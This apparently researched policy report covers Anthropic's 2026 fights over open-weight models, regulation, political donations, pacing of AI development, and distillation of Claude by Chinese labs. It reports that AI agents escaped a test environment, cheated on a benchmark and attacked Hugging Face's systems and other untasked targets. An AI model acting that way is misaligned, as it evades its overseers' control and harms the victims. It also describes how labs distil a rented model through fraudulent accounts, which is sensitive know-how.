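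The break-in at Hugging Face provided the best recent evidence on whether wide access helps attackers or defenders. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused because of their security rules, so it turned to open models that it could run itself. One of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

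This supports the signatories on two points: a closed model caused the damage, and an open one helped the victim. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights, because closed labs could also have helped by giving trusted defenders fuller access. Anthropic already did something similar through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cyber models to find and fix flaws, although a company under attack may not have time to apply.

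Biology may also differ from computer security. Amodei worried that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. He wanted testing to settle such questions. Testing could show how much a model helps an attacker, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast the rest of society could respond, which would be hard to test.

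### The critics and their positions

Venture capitalist David Sacks wrote on X that the whole tech industry "save for Anthropic" had come out for open-source AI, adding, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source." The Next Web quoted his remarks in *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

News outlets disagreed about Sacks's job at the time. Axios called him a White House AI adviser, PPC Land an outside adviser and The Next Web a former one. He had stepped down as White House AI and crypto czar in March, when Reuters reported that he would co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) describes the council as a group of volunteer experts from outside the federal government. So in July he advised the president as the council's co-chair but no longer ran White House AI policy. His view is good evidence of hostility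 to Anthropic among people close to Trump, but it was not a government decision. The Daily Signal listed Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz among the council's members. All three men's companies were among the first 25 signatories.

Bill Gurley, the venture capitalist who later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought it had held back because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". In an opinion piece excerpted by OODA Loop, he argued that companies had spent three decades building large, profitable businesses on open software, and that it was a "category error" to treat open models as a danger that should be licensed and contained. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found it "far more interesting" to see who had not signed than who had. Parker Conrad, chief executive of the software company Rippling,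 accused politically connected investors of mobilising to "protect their bag in Anthropic", according to Newcomer.

In October 2025, during Anthropic's earlier quarrel with Sacks over AI regulation, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. In the same post he praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely, and all three later signed the letter. His defence is sometimes cited against Anthropic's critics. It shows that the company had a prominent supporter in Silicon Valley, but not that he shared its doubts about open weights.

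Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, answered the signatories more sharply than Amodei had. According to the Chinese technology site IT168, he asked when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, and what Microsoft's support for openness meant for Windows and Office. Developers replied by listing projects the two companies had already opened. Schrittwieser had a point about the companies' selective openness, but it doesn't make them wrong about open-weight models.

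### What each side stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs AI models, so more models mean more customers. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia also has a longer-term motive, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of its big customers, want to depend on it less, partly by making their own chips. Users of open models could replace some of that demand. Baseten and Fireworks, two signatories that run models for other companies, were already benefiting from cheap Chinese models, according to Newcomer.

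Other signatories wanted to pay less for AI, and a ban would have raised costs for two of them, DoorDash and the coding company Replit. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices. Replit had tested Kimi K3 and found it "pretty exceptional" at design. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash planned to move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models while keeping its most sensitive work with an American provider.

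Anthropic had the opposite interests. It sold only closed models and was preparing to sell shares, and Moonshot had allegedly copied its model. Cheap open models threatened the prices it could charge. Amodei's proposals on chips and distillation would also slow some of its competitors, so Anthropic would profit if they were adopted, though this does not make them wrong.

Commercial interest explains the other signatures better than those of OpenAI and Google. Both offered mostly closed AI models, so cheap open ones could undercut them too, and OpenAI was also preparing to go public. Forlini suggested that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, because the letter did not oblige it to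 publish anything.

Commercial interest does not fully explain Anthropic's position either. A ban on Chinese open models would have helped the company more directly than almost any other policy, and Amodei publicly opposed one. However, an anonymous source in the Axios report of 20 July said that top labs, or people allied with them, had been urging officials a few times a year to ban open-source models. The source did not name the labs, at least in PPC Land's summary, so the remark neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's denial.

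The AI researcher Yoav Artzi thought everyone in the debate was being opportunistic. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he complained that participants sometimes seemed to keep the discussion shallow on purpose, to avoid complexities that did not suit them. That criticism seems fair of the letter, whose signatories never address the possibility of a model too dangerous to release. It is less fair of Amodei's post, which at least says where he agrees and disagrees.

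### Whether Anthropic contradicted itself

The Next Web accused Anthropic of rejecting an argument from others that it had made for itself. In June, after the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Restricting one model would not eliminate the capability. Supporters of open weights could make the same argument against banning Kimi K3.

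This charge does not hold for bans. The Next Web described Anthropic as silent in July but did not account for Amodei's post, which made much the same argument against banning Chinese open models. He argued that a ban would restrict law-abiding American companies but not dangerous users. His June and July positions on bans are consistent.

The charge has more force against Anthropic's refusal to sign. In June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders defended Anthropic, arguing that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders". In July, Amodei would not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. But the June argument came from Anthropic's supporters, not the company, and concerned access to a model that Anthropic still controlled.

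The Next Web itself offered a reply on Anthropic's behalf, based on that control. Anthropic had asked to keep selling access to its models, not to give their weights away. It could therefore still withdraw them, as it had just done by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Withdrawing a model would limit the damage if its release turned out to be a mistake, but Moonshot could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

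The reply works well when an open model would be the first to offer a dangerous ability without controls. If the only other models with that ability are closed, like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, people can already use it, but under rules and monitoring that an open release would remove. The reply works much less well once a comparable open model is available, because holding back a second one then prevents little harm, for the reason Anthropic gave in June. Anyone who accepts both of Anthropic's arguments should therefore judge a new open model by how much it adds to what people can already download, as well as by how dangerous it is.

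So Anthropic did not contradict itself by fighting the June order and declining to sign the letter. Its call for mandatory testing is harder to reconcile with its objections to the order. The government had acted in response to a security flaw, but Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and called the order disproportionate. Mandatory testing would require similar judgements about every powerful model. Anthropic could consistently want clear rules known in advance while objecting to a sudden order, but Amodei's post did not say who would set the standard or how a company could challenge the result.

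## The record on regulation, donations and allies

Anthropic had already set out in June how mandatory testing might work, after supporting state laws that demanded much less.

### From state laws to an aviation-style regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass three state laws: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws, which he calls transparency laws, require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report critical incidents. He reasoned that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write more specific rules, and that disclosure would supply the evidence for better ones.

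By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough. He proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model or reverse its release. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, having seen the Pentagon blacklist his company four months earlier.

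Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added fines that were tied to a developer's worldwide revenue and would rise with repeated violations. In it, Anthropic also opposed preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the proposal. It wanted states to keep their powers over matters such as child safety.

OpenAI had published a federal plan of its own eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed that plan and found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depended on. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic four months later.

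### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had quietly pitched a draft bill to members of Congress. The 37-page draft does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson confirmed it and said it represented the June proposals (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

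The draft differed from the June proposals in several ways:

| | June proposals | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The same computing threshold, with a $500 million revenue test |
| Who evaluates the models | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and can certify themselves; labs may pay them |
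| When the government can block a model | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Who decides | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, at first for 45 days |
| State law | Stays, unless the federal law is at least as strong as these proposals | Gives way on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations |

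The draft bill would have overridden state laws aimed at catastrophic risk but left most state regulation of AI alone, including laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 among the laws it would have overridden, the three that Amodei was proud of having helped to pass. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

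Critics objected mainly to what Anthropic offered in return for preemption. Preemption alone does not explain their anger, since the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override much the same state laws. An early draft of that bill would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

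The Commerce Department would have had to build its own case and go to court to stop a model. The judge would not have had to defer to the department or the independent evaluator, and would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge would not have been told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Hashim added that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe.

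Under the draft, a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge that disaster was imminent, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA before its plane carries passengers. It is hard to see how the draft "represents" the June proposals on this point or on evaluators. The draft was probably too weak to meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law.

The draft had strengths. Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. The draft's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it would cover more models. After the Pentagon's blacklisting and the June export order, any company might also want a judge to check federal officials' power. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would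 revise the bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough".

### Donations

Anthropic's largest known political gifts went to Public First Action, the nonprofit that Brad Carson co-founded. Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million on 12 February and another $20 million on 21 July. The group wants export controls on chips and more openness from AI companies. It also opposes overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). In the same year that it funded the group, Anthropic circulated a bill that critics saw as overriding state laws without such a standard.

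According to Anthropic, neither gift can be used to influence an election. Public First Action, however, has ties to three political action committees, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. A week after the first gift, the Democratic committee put $450,000 behind Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favours AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee funded by AI billionaires had already spent $1.1 million attacking him. Even if none of Anthropic's money reached Bores, paying for a group's policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Despite this support, Bores later criticised the leaked bill, and Hashim cites him among its critics.

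People at Anthropic also gave money that campaigns could use directly. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. He and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, calls Brown Amodei's "White House whisperer".

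Anthropic's opponents on regulation had more money. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation and has supporters from OpenAI, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so the other three-quarters came from other donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reported that AI companies and leading figures, including Altman, Brockman and Andreessen, had given over $180 million before the midterm elections. It objected to donors on both sides because a handful of companies and investors with a stake in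 the rules were paying to shape them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made the best-known version of the accusation. According to Kahn's (2026) summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, he argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, eliminating competition from startups and open-source models. Sacks predicted that models would queue for approval, as Americans do for driving licences at the DMV, while China moved ahead. Gurley similarly complained of aggressive regulatory capture. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* described a "familiar monopoly strategy" of keeping competitors away from the technology while imposing tight limits on everyone else.

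The argument is strongest if it does not assume bad faith. Anthropic could believe every warning it gives and still profit from the rules that result. A safety test costs roughly the same for any developer, so it takes a larger share of a small company's money. Delay hurts a startup with a few months of cash more than it hurts a company with billions. Anthropic already employs safety researchers and publishes the kind of documents that the state laws require.

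The rules Anthropic supports mostly do not bind small rivals, which is evidence that this is not what is happening. RAISE applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Anthropic's June proposals would exempt any company below both of their financial thresholds, however capable its model. In August, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, 130 times the RAISE threshold. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model, as most do, would face none of these duties.

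The charge is stronger on cost, because the rules should cost Anthropic little. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes at its August rate. Anthropic already had a safety framework, but so did eleven other companies, so the rules required little new work from the other big labs either. SB 315 is more demanding. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028. The revenue-based fines that Anthropic proposed in June would cost it far more than a smaller company for the same offence.

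Companies just above the threshold have the best grounds for complaint. Suppose testing and audits cost $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic. A large developer of open-weight models would be even worse off, since it cannot fix a model after release. The rules could be a barrier for these companies, even if Anthropic never intended one. However, Google, Meta and OpenAI could afford the tests as easily as Anthropic, so Anthropic is not the only company that could comply. People at OpenAI have also funded a campaign against strict rules, which would be odd if those rules greatly benefited the leading labs.

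Amodei answered his critics on X in August. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and he pointed to the exemptions. He thought that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Kahn took his side, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules. The comparison doesn't help much, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Carson, whose group takes Anthropic's money, had offered weaker defences than the exemptions. He put the criticism down to jealousy, and in June he said his group's fundraising showed politicians that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support safeguards.

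The leaked bill is the most self-serving item in the record because it would have made Anthropic and its competitors harder to regulate. It would have done little to hold those competitors back, the motive Sacks alleges, because OpenAI and Google would have had the same protection from the Commerce Department. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

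### Who else wanted to slow down

On 28 July, three days after OpenAI and Google signed the open-weights letter without Anthropic, employees of all the leading American labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories, and Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

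The signatories of this petition were employees, not companies, although Axios wrote that Anthropic had joined it. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything. The break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed many of the signatories. They also shared a practical problem, because a lab that slowed down by itself would lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also discussed the "need" to slow development.

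Pachocki went further in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown outright. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the whole internet.

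His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals.

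Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Axios later reported that Hassabis had also backed the call. The leaders of Anthropic's three main American rivals thus supported it, at least in words, on what it considers the most important question in AI policy. Karpf, however, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. He claims that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement that slowed everyone equally would leave Anthropic in front.

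In November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and powers to pace the whole frontier. One limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

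Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" too. The label fits the waiting period poorly, because a company only has to wait if it has just trained a much stronger model. That will usually be a leading company, and the others can use those weeks to catch up. The label fits the audits and embedded evaluators somewhat better, because they would cost a newcomer proportionally more. Sacks also objected that China would not adopt the same constraints, an objection that does not depend on Anthropic's motives. Amodei's answer was to seek an agreement with China while keeping the export controls on chips.

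On 9 November, Anthropic also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, seven other companies and six countries, including France and Canada. The Next Web reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Signing committed them to little, because the text provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Still, Google's missing signature in November is as much a sign of isolation as Anthropic's in July.

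### The split with safety advocates

Sacks thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, but many people who worry about catastrophic risk thought it wanted too little. Calvin said the leaked bill had made him "viscerally angry". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

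Calvin also listed nine reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic had become. Some concerned its growth, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Others concerned its promises, including the end of its commitment to pause. He also brought up a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic had blamed a misconfigured test for incidents of Claude hacking people.

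In a long reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the letter to Congress better. He regarded the growth as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary flexibility. He then listed decisions that had cost the company money. It had backed SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than California passed. It had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions were costly, but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

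The two lists reflect a disagreement about strategy. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a careful company pushes its rivals to copy its safety practices, and he thinks this works much better when that company is in the lead. If he is right, the chips and computing deals help make AI safer. Many of his critics think the main danger is the speed of the race, in which case the same deals increase the danger and good policies at Anthropic would not make up for it.

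The break became public during the share sale. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that improves itself. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler added that many researchers he knew thought it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the center.

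Nolan describes the people who broke with Anthropic as some prominent figures in the field, and nobody has measured how many others agree with them. A hundred protesters is also a small number compared with a staff of more than 5,000. But Anthropic recruited most of its early employees from this community and, for most of its history, considered it one of its closest allies, unlike Sacks and Gurley, who had never supported the company.

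## Claims of copying by Chinese labs and by Anthropic

The Trump administration fought Anthropic over military use and export controls, but backed the company's accusation that Chinese labs had distilled Claude. Critics replied that Anthropic had trained Claude on pirated books.

### How a lab distils a model it can only rent

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the company's later reports describe roughly four steps in distilling Claude without permission:

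1. **Access.** Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Labs therefore go through resellers, known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards.
2. **Questions.** The lab sends huge numbers of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, usually coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.
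3. **Collection.** It saves the answers and cleans them up. It also tries to get the model's reasoning, because a worked solution teaches more than a bare answer.
4. **Training.** It trains its own model on the answers. It can also use Claude as an examiner, which grades the weaker model's attempts so that training can reinforce the good ones.

Providers can rarely identify a distiller from a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Providers therefore look for accounts that share payment details or act in sync, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and repetitive prompts about a few valuable skills.

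Anthropic says it traced the accounts behind one campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

An AI company can miss distillation or mistake legitimate use for it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a large business customer or a researcher running a benchmark can look like a distiller.

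### Anthropic's numbers

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren about Alibaba (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). In the letter, it alleged that Alibaba had illicitly extracted Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, added more labs and much larger totals.

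| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February or June | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
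| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Even if the second figure includes every exchange in the first, it also includes more than 120 million others. Either Alibaba increased its rate of exchanges after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The June figures for Alibaba average about 1,150 per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily produce that many, since a coding tool sends a new request for each step of a task. But a lab copying a model could also keep its average low by using many accounts, so the low average doesn't show whether Alibaba was copying. At the peak Anthropic described in September, just over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges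 a day, or about 850 each, which is harder to explain as ordinary use.

None of these numbers measures how much a Chinese model gained. An exchange can be one line or many pages, and a lab may discard most of them. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but the September report gives no measurements.

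Some of the traffic had uses beyond gathering training material. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, reselling Claude under its own name. Moonshot also saved at least some of them for training. Most of Zhipu's requests were for cleaning up material it had already collected.

Anthropic's account of Alibaba's methods is better evidence than the totals. Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would write out its reasoning, then converted the results into training data for three versions of its Qwen models. Anthropic may have seen some of this directly, because Alibaba's engineers were also using Claude to help build their training systems. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs.

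Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt that distillation explains all of the Chinese labs' progress. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best one. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5. Yet it warned at the end of September that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). If both statements are right, Zhipu either got those skills from other models or developed much of them itself.

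### The White House claim about Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on 22 July that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. He did not say what the information was. He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. In the same statement, quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he called legitimate distillation "vital" and objected only to covert, large-scale distillation.

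Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted him alongside AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

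Xian's argument is a good one against the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, since training a model that size from scratch takes much longer than two weeks, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. Labs usually teach a model skills such as coding late in training, when two weeks of new data could still help. Moonshot also had slightly longer than Xian allowed, because Anthropic first released Fable 5 in June, before the export order led the company to switch the model off.

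On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the claim in a joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as saying that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also listed 18 American models, including Fable 5, that Moonshot had allegedly used for Kimi K2 and K3.

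Anthropic's September report does not support the claim about Fable. Its section on Moonshot describes attacks on Opus, a less capable Claude model, and does not mention K3. The report describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable. The government may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable to make K3.

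The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. It includes a detail from Anthropic's February post, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But its material on GPT, Gemini and Grok goes well beyond what Anthropic could have seen on its own service. The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly distinguished this from government direction.

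The agencies also advised providers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Researchers had criticised Anthropic for this kind of practice over Fable 5. The agencies wanted providers to tell legitimate researchers about such changes, but a provider that wrongly suspected a researcher of distillation would not know to tell them.

### The Chinese replies and Alibaba's ban

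Most of the accused companies said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to The Next Web. China's embassy in Washington defended them, calling a White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, an embassy spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

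Alibaba denied wrongdoing without addressing the details. The fullest defence came from Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in an interview with the state-run Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted him as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic does not dispute that distillation is common. It objects to fake accounts and broken terms of service, which Tian's defence does not address. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying other people's conversations with Claude to use as training data.

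Alibaba soon had its own complaint against Anthropic. On 30 June a Reddit user reported finding hidden code in Claude Code that checked whether a computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether it connected through addresses linked to Chinese companies, including Alibaba. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*, Claude Code passed the result to Anthropic by changing the date format and a punctuation mark in the text it sent, changes a user would not notice. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called it "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation. Anthropic removed the code the next day.

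Alibaba then put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software and barred employees from using it starting 10 July. An insider told the Chinese business publication Caixin that staff would have to uninstall Anthropic's models and tools and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding assistant (*Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns*, 2026).

Alibaba's ban hardly lost Anthropic a customer, because Anthropic's rules already barred Alibaba from being one. The ban does suggest that enough employees were using Claude to justify it, and so some of the traffic Anthropic saw from Alibaba may have been ordinary programming. The hidden code hurt Anthropic's reputation more than its sales, because Anthropic asks customers to trust it with their work and had secretly collected information about some of them, even if it had a good reason to look for resellers.

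### The pirated books

A federal judge in San Francisco approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers two days before Kratsios accused Moonshot, and the timing left Anthropic open to a charge of hypocrisy.

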